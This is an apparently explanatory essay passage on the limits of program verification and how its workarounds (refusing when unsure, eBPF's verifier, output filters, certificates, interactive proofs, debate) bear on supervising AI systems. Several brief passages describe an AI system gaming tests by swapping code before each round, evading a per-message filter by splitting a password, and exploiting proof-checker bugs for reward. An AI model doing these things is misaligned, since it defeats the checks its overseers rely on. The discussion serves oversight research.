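This rule satisfies the theorem's assumptions. In particular, it breaks the program that returns its input unchanged. But if the first version returns y + 1 on input y, the later versions return y + 2, y + 3 and so on. They all finish on every input, and no two compute the same function. An induction of a few lines certifies the whole infinite series.

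Whether someone can certify future versions depends on the rule governing changes and on the starting program, and designers have some choice over both. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small set of changes, but says the system would then lose capacity for self-improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also restricts changes, by requiring a proof before each rewrite, but Löb's theorem makes some useful rewrites hard to approve.

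### Supervisors for supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if no simple checker can certify a general AI system, using another AI system to supervise it leads to an endless series of supervisors. In this argument, a supervisor that is good enough must be as general as the system it supervises, so it needs a supervisor too.

The argument that supervisors must be so general starts with verifiers that only observe behaviour. Any verifier that finishes can observe only finitely many outputs, so a system can behave well on those and badly on the rest. For example, suppose testers try `Find` on lists of up to a thousand entries, then up to two thousand, and so on. A system can pass every test by replacing `Find` before each round with a version that is correct only up to the new limit.

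A grader that also reads the program's text doesn't have this limit. Ma and colleagues' verifier can establish that `Find` is correct on infinitely many lists without running it on any of them. A supervisor can also be much simpler than the system it supervises if that system has to provide a proof. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but a program that always finishes can check it line by line. Gumbau Mezquita lists this method among ways to contain AI systems and describes the verifier as fast, but notes that the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is a real drawback, but the method still doesn't require a supervisor more general than the system.

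The theorem about the series also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself under a rule that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. A proof checker with fixed code doesn't meet this assumption. People still need a reason to trust the checker, and Gödel's second theorem limits how much of that reason can come from the checker's own proof system. But they can examine a short, fixed program themselves, without building a more capable system to do it.

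Melo and colleagues describe a similar series for computers with finite memory, in which verifying each computer takes a much larger one. This is true if the only method is to step through all of the smaller computer's states. However, the program that does the stepping is a short loop, which a person can prove correct for memories of every size without a third computer to simulate the second.

Gumbau Mezquita also applies the argument to *scalable oversight*, research on how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. One proposal is debate, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The argument is more persuasive here, because the supervisor is often another trained model that judges samples of behaviour, and its developers may retrain it later. Without a proof about that model, its approval is not a guarantee, but experiments can measure how often it approves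 something bad.

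## Limiting what is generated and allowing the verdict "unknown"

Compilers and operating systems check programs without a perfect grader. Their designers avoid the diagonal argument by giving up one of its premises. They can let the grader answer "unknown", restrict the language that programs use, stop programs that run too long, check each output as it appears, or prevent the generator from accessing the grader.

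### Refusing when unsure

The simulation loop may never finish, so a user could wait forever for its verdict. Practical tools usually let the grader leave some cases unsettled instead. In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach infer from Turing's and Rice's theorems that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate. Slides from a Brown University course describe an analyser that returns either "definitely halts" or "might halt" and makes mistakes only in a predictable direction.

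Suppose program d contains an analyser A of this kind and runs it on d's own source. If A returns "definitely halts", d loops forever; otherwise, d stops. If A is sound, it can't return "definitely halts", because d would then loop. So A returns "might halt", and d stops. This verdict is true, and its only drawback is that A rejects a program that halts. In the version of d that imitates `Find`, A rejects a program that is correct on every list.

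Better engineering can reduce the number of good programs that a sound tool refuses, but not to zero, because adding d to a list of approved programs creates a new analyser that refuses its own version of d. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a form of Rice's theorem for analysers and verifiers in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*.

The second verdict has to be "might halt", because "runs forever" would be wrong about d. A system can still refuse to run anything that A doesn't approve, as long as nobody treats a refusal as proof of a fault.

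Type checkers work this way too. Rust is a programming language whose compiler checks how programs use *references*, which give one part of a program access to data that another part holds. At any moment, a piece of data may have either one reference that can change it or any number of references that can only read it. mimmyjau's *Rust Ownership and Borrowing Cheatsheet* adapts this example from the Rust Book, a guide to the language:

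```
let mut a = [0, 1, 2, 3];
let x = &mut a[0];
let y = &a[1];
*x += 1;
```

Here x can change the first entry of the array and y can read the second. The last line adds 1 to the first entry, which is safe because x and y refer to different entries. The compiler still rejects the program because it treats a reference to one entry as a reference to the whole array. A more detailed rule could accept this example by comparing the positions 0 and 1. But programs often calculate positions as they run, and no rule can always determine whether two such calculations will ever give the same position.

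The Rust Book's *Fixing Ownership Errors* tells programmers to expect the compiler to reject some safe programs as well as unsafe ones. Another chapter, *RefCell&lt;T&gt; and the Interior Mutability Pattern*, explains why the compiler rejects safe programs rather than risk accepting unsafe ones. If it accepted incorrect programs, nobody could rely on its guarantees, whereas rejecting a correct program only inconveniences the programmer.

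The chapter also says that a programmer can avoid some rejections by wrapping data in a type called `RefCell`, which counts the references while the program runs and stops the program if it breaks the rule. The compiler then accepts more safe programs, but a mistake may not appear until the program is in use.

### Languages that are easier to judge

In some restricted languages, a grader can be sound and complete even for the all-inputs task. A *finite-state* program has a fixed number of possible memory states and reads its input one symbol at a time. Suppose such a program reads a number x and then a list of numbers, all from 0 to 15. For each entry in the list, it must print "yes" if the entry is the first occurrence of x and "no" otherwise. A correct program needs only 18 states: one for the start, one for each of the 16 possible values of x while it searches, and one for after it has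 found x.

A grader can check another finite-state program by running it alongside the correct one and listing every pair of states the two can reach together. If they print the same thing from every such pair, they agree on lists of any length. A program that ignores everything after the first thousand entries needs about 16,000 states, so the grader must examine fewer than 300,000 pairs, and the outputs will differ in at least one of them.

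However, no finite-state program can do everything `Find` does. `Find` returns a position as a number, and a program with fixed memory can't count the entries of arbitrarily long lists.

In *loop-free* code, each instruction runs at most once, so a program of a thousand instructions finishes within a thousand steps. If the input has a fixed number of bits, a grader can in principle check every input, although this may take too long. A loop-free `Find` for lists of up to 100 entries needs 100 copies of the code that compares an entry with x, and it can't handle longer lists.

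Some languages accept only programs that are guaranteed to finish. Loop programs fix the number of passes before each loop begins, and Rocq rejects recursive programs unless they pass a termination check. Even in these languages, whether a program is correct on all inputs is undecidable.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux's eBPF system combines a restricted language with a grader that rejects any program it cannot confirm is safe. The system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for purposes such as networking and security. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes how this lets users modify a running kernel without replacing it. Because a faulty program could crash the machine or leak secrets, the *eBPF verifier* checks every program before it runs.

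According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, programs must finish within a reasonable time and must not read arbitrary or uninitialised memory. They must release any lock they take, and network programs must not read beyond the packet they are handling.

According to Linux kernel documentation, the check has two steps. The verifier first examines the program's possible jumps and rejects programs with unreachable instructions. It then follows every path from the first instruction, recording what each register could contain. For example, if a register could hold any number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier follows one path with the range 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30.

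The verifier must finish too, so it rejects a program if it has examined a million instructions without completing the check. This limit covers all paths together. Before version 5.3 of Linux, the verifier rejected every program that contained a loop, and programmers had to write out each pass separately. It now accepts loops but follows them pass by pass. A loop of 20 instructions that runs 100 times therefore uses at least 2,000 of the million.

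#### Safe programs that it rejects

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program has an 800-byte space in memory. It first writes u bytes there, where u is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − u bytes directly after them. The second write can't go past the end, because

$$u + (800 - u) = 800$$

But the verifier records only a range for each number, not how the two are related. Both u and 800 − u have the range 0 to 800, so the verifier gives their sum the range 0 to 1,600. It rejects the program because 1,600 is past the end.

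Such rejections create a lot of work for programmers. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects that programmers had made because the verifier rejected safe programs. In 27 of them, the programmers had split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of one caching system had to write seven programs when two would have been enough in principle. The cause of a rejection can also be hard to find. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that the error message marks where verification stopped, which may be far from where the program lost the proof it needed.

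One remedy is to restrict the generator further. Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025) argue for small special-purpose languages in which every valid program translates into eBPF code that passes the verifier. Programmers could then avoid rejections without being eBPF experts, but only for tasks that one of these languages covers.

*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a flaw that persisted for more than three years and could make the verifier wrongly reject a program because of code that would never run. Suppose a register must contain 15 and the program tests whether it is at most 10. The answer is always no, but the verifier could still follow the "yes" path, with contradictory records of the register's value, and reject the program because of code on that path.

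The eBPF verifier can refuse a program that a running system depends on. In one incident, it rejected valid networking programs when a machine restarted, and a whole cluster lost its network connections. The Rust compiler's mistakes are less dangerous because it checks programs during development.

#### Unsafe programs that it accepts

The verifier is meant to be sound, but its code has had many errors. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025, 520 of them in the verifier. Most came from records of Linux bug fixes, and only 197 from public vulnerability databases. The figures therefore measure how many faults developers found and fixed, not how many attacks succeeded.

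One of these faults is CVE-2022-23222. From Linux 5.8, a program could request memory and receive either an address or, if the request failed, 0. The verifier should have stopped programs from doing arithmetic on this result before they checked whether it was 0, but its list of forbidden cases omitted this new type of result. A program could therefore copy the result and add 1 to the copy. On the path where the result was 0, the verifier recorded the copy as 0 too, although it was 1. An attacker could use this difference to read and write arbitrary kernel memory.

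Proofs about the verifier help, but only for the parts they cover. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that a project called Agni has proved the verifier's arithmetic and jump operations sound in versions up to 7.1-rc1. The proof doesn't cover every rule about pointers, or the kernel functions that eBPF programs call.

A program can also obey every rule and still leak secrets. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine kinds of bug that the verifier accepts. Its system, which uses the language model Opus 4.6, found and fixed nine real bugs, one of which leaked about 4 kilobytes of kernel memory for each file name. The verifier can check that copied data fits in its destination, but not where the original text ends.

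Verifier bugs have changed who may use eBPF. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) counts 56 publicly listed eBPF vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2023, most of them in the verifier, and reports that the Linux community now largely considers it unsafe to let ordinary users load eBPF programs. The verifier therefore mainly protects against mistakes by trusted users. A generator that kept trying programs until one passed would test the verifier more severely, because it could find errors in it without searching for them.

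### Limits on a run and on a whole loop

A step limit, such as fuel, prevents a program from running forever. But limiting each part of a computation may not usefully limit the whole. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, wrote an eBPF program that passed the verifier and then ran for 800 seconds. The program nested one call to `bpf_loop`, a kernel function that repeats a piece of eBPF code a given number of times, inside another.

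They calculated that a program with more nested loops could run for millions of years if it also used *tail calls*, which pass control to another eBPF program that the verifier has checked separately. If each loop makes a million passes, four nested loops make 10²⁴ passes, which would take over 30 million years at a billion passes a second. In slides for a talk on termination, Sahu lists other kernel functions that weaken the guarantee, including one that runs a piece of code for every entry in a table.

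An AI agent that calls a language model in a loop can have a similar problem. Suppose it has to make two tests pass, and every change that fixes one breaks the other. It could alternate between two versions of the code forever, even though each call to the model finishes.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose a counter that limits the number of calls in the whole loop. For example, if each call may produce 4,000 tokens and the counter allows 50 calls, the model produces at most 200,000 tokens. They also suggest building the limit into the model, so that after a fixed number of calls it always gives a final answer that ends the loop.

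The limit must cover everything the agent starts. If the agent can start other agents, they must all share one counter, because otherwise each could start more agents with fresh allowances. Any program the agent runs also needs a limit, since a single program could run forever.

A limit will sometimes stop a task that was about to succeed. Stopping a program halfway can also cause damage, for example if it holds a lock that other programs are waiting for. Rex, the system that Jia, Qin and colleagues built as an alternative to eBPF, uses timers to stop programs that run too long and a mechanism to release their resources safely. An agent that changes files or sends messages may be harder to stop safely, because its developers can't always undo what it has done.

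### Filtering each output

Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that checks each output before anyone uses it. Let M be a model that always finishes, and let J be the judge, which returns 1 if an output is acceptable for its input. The designers choose a default output o⁺ that the judge accepts for the given input. The filtered system then returns

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = 1\\ o^{+} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

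The judge accepts every output of this system, because each one either passed the check or is an acceptable default. This holds even if M is a network that nobody understands. It doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the designers build the system to produce only acceptable outputs, so they don't have to find out whether M always does.

Suppose M is the thousand-entry version of `Find`, and x first occurs at position 1,200 in a list of 1,500 entries. M wrongly returns 1,500. The judge checks the list, finds x at position 1,200 and rejects the answer. The system then returns the default, "no answer". The designers have to count this as acceptable, although the original specification of `Find` doesn't allow it. Under that specification, the only acceptable default would be the correct position, so the filter would have to solve the problem itself.

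A model gains nothing by containing a copy of the judge. It can run the copy on a planned output and then produce something else, but the real judge examines the final output. Program d, by contrast, could defeat its grader because its behaviour came after the verdict.

The filter guarantees only what the judge checks. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. A final step can force the network's output to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability must, but the output may still be 0.99 for a picture of a dog.

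If the outputs are programs, no judge that always finishes can correctly decide, for every program, whether it works on all inputs. The designers can use a sound verifier as the judge and replace every program that it can't prove correct. Like any grader that refuses when unsure, this filter will reject some correct outputs.

A judge that sees one output at a time can also miss harm that several outputs cause together. For example, if the judge blocks any message that contains a password, an agent could send half the password in one message and half in the next. Melo and colleagues note that putting a model in a loop breaks the guarantee when the judge's standard covers only single outputs. Designers can give the judge the whole history, but they then need a rule for which histories are acceptable.

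Filtering also takes time on every run, because the judge has to check each output. If it rejects many of them, users will often get an unhelpful default.

### Graders that the generator cannot call

Program d has to run the grader and reverse its verdict. Melo and colleagues observe that a program that fools a verifier this way contains the verifier's code, so it must be at least as high as the verifier in a hierarchy of computing power. Designers can therefore keep the grader above the programs it judges. For example, a Python grader can run any Loop program, but no Loop program can run all other Loop programs. Likewise, a computer can judge the programs on another computer that has much less memory.

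Hiding the grader's code doesn't put the grader on a higher level, because the generator's language can still express d. Letting generated programs call the grader can also remove the separation. If a Loop program could send a text to the Python grader and receive its verdict before finishing, it could send its own source and do the opposite of the verdict, even though the Loop language is too weak to express the grader. Designers therefore have to limit what a generated program can call, as well as the language it is written in.

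Even a higher-level grader can't decide, for every Loop program, whether that program is correct on all inputs. It can give exact verdicts on single runs, but may need much more time or memory than the programs it judges. The separation also stops the generator from writing some useful programs, including graders as powerful as the one that judges its output.

| Design | Premise dropped | Guarantee kept | Cost |
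|---|---|---|---|
| Grader that may run forever | The grader always finishes | Every verdict is right | Some programs never get a verdict |
| Grader that may answer "unknown" | The grader must settle every case | Every accepted program is good | Refuses some good programs |
| Finite-state programs, or loop-free programs with fixed-size inputs | The language can run the grader | Exact verdicts on all inputs | Excludes many useful programs, and checking can take too long |
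| Built-in termination checks | Programs can run forever | Every run finishes | Excludes some programs that finish, and correctness on all inputs stays undecidable |
| Step limit on the whole run | Programs can run forever | Every run ends by a known point | Stops some tasks early, perhaps with work half done |
| Output filter | The system can produce unacceptable outputs | The judge accepts every output | Extra time and unhelpful defaults, with no protection beyond the judge's rule |
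| Grader at a higher level | Programs can run or call the grader | Exact verdicts on single runs | The grader may need far more computing power, and the generator can't write programs as powerful as the grader |

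## Making the generator supply evidence that a small checker can test

A sound grader must reject every good program that it can't prove good, but it can reject fewer of them if the generator supplies the proof. A *certificate* is evidence that the generator supplies with an output, and the *trusted checker* is the small program that tests the output against this evidence. Because the checker doesn't have to find the evidence, its task can be decidable and require little computation even when the original question is undecidable.

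For example, no program can decide in general whether a program finishes on a given input. But the generator can supply a number k and claim that the program finishes within k steps. The checker then runs the program for k steps and accepts if it has stopped. This check always finishes and never accepts a false claim, and every program that finishes has a suitable k. All one-sidedly decidable questions have such certificates, because k can be the number of steps the confirming program takes to return yes. A rejection means only that the program didn't finish within k steps, so the checker isn't wrong if the program finishes later.

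Certificates can also save time on decidable questions. Suppose `Find` searches a list of a million numbers in increasing order. By repeatedly halving the list, it can determine that x is missing after reading about 20 entries. If it also returns the position of the last entry below x, a checker needs to read only that entry and the next to confirm that x falls between them. If the list isn't sorted, this evidence doesn't prove that x is missing, and the checker has to read every entry.

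### Checking one result

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, replaced the question of whether a program is right on every input with the question of whether it was right this time. Their checker receives an input x and a program P that may be faulty, and it can run P on x and on other inputs. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P's answer on x.
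- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects it.

If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may give either verdict, so it never has to decide whether P is right on every input. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than P, not counting the time it spends running P, because a checker that solved the problem the same way P does might repeat P's mistake. A research grant summary on Grantome describes program checking as a compromise between verifying a program, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

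The standard example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and returns C. Computing the product again by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test instead picks a vector r whose n entries are each 0 or 1 at random, and checks whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about n² steps, and the test does this three times. If C is the right product, the two sides are always equal.

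Suppose the program gets one entry wrong:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C should be 50. With r = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), and the test misses it.

To see that the test misses a wrong product at most half the time, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in row i and column j. The test can pass only if row i of D multiplied by r gives 0. Once every entry of r except the jth is chosen, this product is a fixed number plus d times the jth entry. Setting that entry to 0 or 1 therefore gives different results, at most one of which is 0. Since the jth entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the test passes with probability at most 1/2.

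If a matrix product is wrong, the chance that twenty independent trials all miss the error is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the twenty trials take about 6 billion steps, while the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications.

Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but none is as fast as the test on very large matrices. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. So for this problem, unlike for 3-SAT, we know that checking an answer takes fewer steps than finding one.

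The checker must choose r after it receives C. If the generator had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass the check. Having the checker's source code doesn't help it, though, because the code doesn't reveal future coin flips.

### Answers that come with certificates

A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with every answer. For example, an algorithm that finds the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 could return 21 along with the numbers 7 and −3. A checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that

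$$7\times 462 - 3\times 1071 = 21$$

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left side, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. The check doesn't depend on how the algorithm found 7 and −3, or on whether the algorithm would work on other numbers.

For some problems, one answer is much easier to certify than the other. If a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment proves it. If it isn't, the solver can supply a *resolution* proof. Resolution takes one clause that contains a variable and another that contains its negation, and combines everything else in them into a new clause. Consider the clauses

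$$x\lor y,\quad x\lor\lnot y,\quad \lnot x\lor y,\quad \lnot x\lor\lnot y$$

The first two give x, and the last two give ¬x. These contradict each other, so no assignment satisfies all four.

Practical solvers derive new clauses in a similar way and can write each one to a file. An older format for these files leaves the checker to work out why each clause follows, according to the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The newer LRAT format includes the reason, so the checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Mathlib can turn an LRAT file into a theorem that Lean's kernel checks, so the user has to trust the kernel and the formula but not the solver.

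One can also prove in advance that a solver will always produce a certificate. Gadgil's *SAT Solver-Prover in Lean 4* describes SATurn, a solver that returns either a solution or a proof that none exists. Lean's compiler verified that SATurn finishes on every valid input and always returns one of the two.

### Programs that come with proofs

When the output is itself a program, a certificate can cover all its inputs. George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code* in the 1990s for computers that run programs from untrusted sources. The method has four steps:

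1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as "never write outside this block of memory".
2. The supplier sends a program and a proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. A tool on the owner's computer reads the program and works out a logical formula that implies that the program is safe.
4. A proof checker confirms that the supplier's proof is a proof of that formula.

The program can then run at full speed, because the owner's computer doesn't need to check each memory access. Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on programs that filter network packets, which is also one of eBPF's uses.

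The eBPF verifier has to establish that a program is safe without a supplied proof, so it rejects the safe program that writes u bytes and then up to 800 − u more. With proof-carrying code, the supplier could include the line u + (800 − u) = 800, which is easy to check.

If someone tampers with the program on the way, the formula in step 3 changes. Either the supplied proof doesn't prove the new formula and the owner rejects the program, or it does and the altered program is safe too. The owner therefore doesn't have to trust the supplier or the network, but must trust the policy, the proof checker and the tool that works out the formula. That tool also needs an accurate description of what each machine instruction does.

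### Large proofs and small kernels

Proof assistants such as Lean use the same division of labor for mathematics. The generator submits a formal statement and a proof, and the kernel checks the proof. People, search programs or language models can write the proof by any method, because its acceptance depends only on the kernel's check.

Until recently, writing such proofs was too much work for most mathematicians. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimated that formalising one page of a textbook proof took days or weeks, even if the computer already had the necessary definitions. Language models now do most of this work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a project in which its Claude model wrote a Lean version of Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof. According to Anthropic, humans wrote no Lean code except the one-line statement of the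 theorem. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model worked largely on its own for eleven days and produced 13 million lines.

That theorem already had a proof that people could read. AI systems have since submitted proofs of statements that nobody had proved before, and Lean has accepted them:

- In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents worked on it.
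- In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on October 16 and that OpenAI had checked it in Lean by the next day.
- In November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's proof takes up about 70 pages as a paper and about 73,000 lines in Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*.

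The kernel could not have found any of these proofs, but it didn't need to be more capable to check them. It applies fixed rules to a finite text, even when the theorem is about every possible algorithm.

Experts have begun to rely on the kernel's check before they understand a proof. Two days after OpenAI announced the refutation, Lance Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that the hypothesis was "toast", though he had not verified the proof himself. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but it still refutes the hypothesis. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had proved a weak form of a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and left the strong form open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that OpenAI's proof of the strong form was correct because a Lean version reportedly existed, but he expected to need time to digest it. Anthropic published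 its proof of VP ≠ VNP before any human mathematician had checked it.

Mathematicians also use Lean to establish who proved something first. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) compares a Lean proof to a timestamp that lets people claim a theorem before they write it up properly. One mathematician held back a related result because its Lean verification was not finished.

A certificate of this kind shows only that the theorem is true. Fortnow, Yuen and others still had to study the proofs to learn why the theorems hold and what else the methods could do.

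### How often models can write verified code

The same approach works for software if a language model writes a program along with whatever the verifier needs to prove it correct. The success rate depends heavily on the verifier. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models solved 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 27% in Lean. Dafny passes proof obligations to an automatic solver, which fills in many steps, while a Lean user normally has to write much more of the proof.

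The models that Ma and colleagues trained did better in 2026, scoring more than 90% on two other sets of problems. But all these tests provide the specification, so the scores don't measure how well a model can write one from a customer's vague request. Lean also publishes a leaderboard for difficult formalisation problems. A system called Axiom Prover has solved 264 of them, but they are mathematical theorems rather than programs.

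A failure in these tests is usually harmless, because the system ends up with no verified program instead of a wrong one. The system can also retry any number of times. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 27%, at least one of ten would succeed about 96% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails ten times on a hard problem will probably fail again. Retrying is riskier with an ordinary test suite, because every new attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

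### Questioning a prover

In an *interactive proof*, the evidence is a series of answers to a verifier's questions. The generator, called the *prover*, may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has only polynomial time and can make random choices. For any true claim, some prover must nearly always convince the verifier, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false claim.

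Suppose a prover claims that two networks, G and H, have different shapes, meaning that no relabelling of G's points turns it into H. The verifier can test this claim without comparing the networks:

1. The verifier secretly picks G or H by flipping a coin, and shuffles the labels of its points.
2. It shows the prover the shuffled network and asks which one it came from.

If the shapes differ, a powerful prover can always tell which network was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no information about the coin flip, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Blum and Kannan used the same method to check programs that compare networks.

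Interactive proofs can do much more than this. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier can use them to check the answer to any question that a program can decide using polynomial memory. His proof builds on the *sum-check protocol*, which Fortnow and three colleagues had devised shortly before.

Suppose g is a polynomial in n variables, and the prover claims that its values add up to K over all 2ⁿ ways to set the variables to 0 or 1. If g is 1 whenever a program fails and 0 otherwise, K is the number of failures. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, so that only the remainder after dividing by p matters. The protocol then works as follows:

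1. The prover sends a polynomial s in the first variable alone, and claims that it is what remains of g after adding over all the others.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = K, and picks a random number r.
3. The prover must now show that g adds up to s(r) when the first variable is fixed at r. This is a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer.
4. After n rounds no variables remain, and the verifier works out the single remaining value of g itself.

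If K is wrong, an honest s would fail the check in step 2, so the prover has to send a false one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. So unless r happens to be one of them, the prover is left with another false claim to defend. Over all n rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most

$$\frac{nd}{p}$$

which is tiny if p is large enough. The verifier carries out n short rounds instead of 2ⁿ runs. But the prover may still have to add up all 2ⁿ values, so the protocol is useful only if someone can do that work.

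With two provers, even some undecidable questions have short interactive proofs. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that if a program eventually finishes, two provers who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate can convince a polynomial-time verifier that it does. The program may run far longer than the verifier could follow. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because if the program never finishes, the verifier may learn only that the provers failed to convince it.

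#### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems through *debate*, in which two models argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Suppose the models disagree about the result of a million-step computation. The first model writes down the state of the computation after 500,000 steps. If the second model agrees with that state, the dispute is about the second half, and if not, it is about the first half. They divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by carrying it out.

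The judge checks one step instead of a million, but only if at least one model is honest and knows where the other went wrong. Two copies of the same model might make the same mistake, leaving the judge no dispute to settle.

Most arguments don't divide into steps this neatly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each person judged only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable. The paper also reviews experiments that compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate.

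#### Verifiers who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues then study a person who questions one model and may check its answers incorrectly. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The schedule has to meet J requirements, and the organiser checks one at random. If there is a conflict, this check finds it with probability at least 1/J.

If J is 100 and only one requirement fails, finding the conflict with 99% probability takes about 460 random checks, with repeats allowed. Checking all 100 requirements in order would be quicker. Random checks save work only when a false claim fails many of them. In Freivalds' test, at least half of all possible vectors reveal an error even if only one number in the matrix is wrong.

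Each extra check is also another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim that needs 20 checks is guaranteed only about a two-in-three chance of passing. Zhang and colleagues prove that a true claim passes with at least the probability that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round. They also show when several easy checks are better than one difficult check that takes the same total effort. To apply these results to a particular task, someone has to supply its error rates. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier, and whether accepted answers were more accurate depended on the task and the pair of models.

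#### Models that prove their own answers

A *self-proving model* is trained to convince a fixed verifier program that each of its answers is correct. Noga Amit and colleagues tested the idea with a small model that computes greatest common divisors and supplies the two multipliers, such as 7 and −3 above. Zhang and colleagues explain that the verifier protects against false answers from every possible prover, but that a model's ability to prove its correct answers holds only on average over some set of inputs. The model may fail to supply a proof on an unusual input, and the user will see that it has failed.

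In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check also made them easier for people with limited time to check. Unlike a program that checks multipliers, a weaker model has no proven limit on how often it will accept a false answer.

### Correct programs with no usable certificate

Even a perfect checker can't accept every correct program, because some have no certificate at all. Take any sound checker that always finishes, and consider a version of `Find` that does the following on a list of n entries:

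1. It looks through the first n possible texts for a certificate that this same program is correct.
2. If it finds one that the checker accepts, it returns the length of the list plus one.
3. Otherwise, it runs the correct `Find`.

If the checker accepted text number 5,000 as a certificate, the program would be wrong on every list of at least 5,000 entries, so the checker would have accepted a false claim. Since the checker is sound, no certificate exists, step 2 never happens, and the program is correct on every list. This proof of correctness assumes that the checker is sound, which a consistent checker's own proof system generally can't establish, by Gödel's second theorem.

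Other certificates exist but are too long to use. By the *pigeonhole principle*, n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest resolution proof of this principle grows exponentially with n. Proofs that add up inequalities are much shorter, because adding them amounts to counting the pigeons and the holes. Most researchers believe that no proof system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula, but this is an open problem.

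A short certificate may also be hard to find. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the lengths of the formula and its shortest proof.

### Errors in the checker

A bug in the checker can cause it to accept a false claim as a theorem. In the comments on the Navier–Stokes post on Computational Complexity, one reader asked how much a Lean certificate proves if Lean still has bugs. A commenter who had talked to better-informed people reported that such bugs were rare and seemed to appear only in examples designed to exploit them. Another replied that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well find a way to exploit one. This is a reasonable worry, since a system rewarded whenever the checker accepts gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for producing a valid proof.

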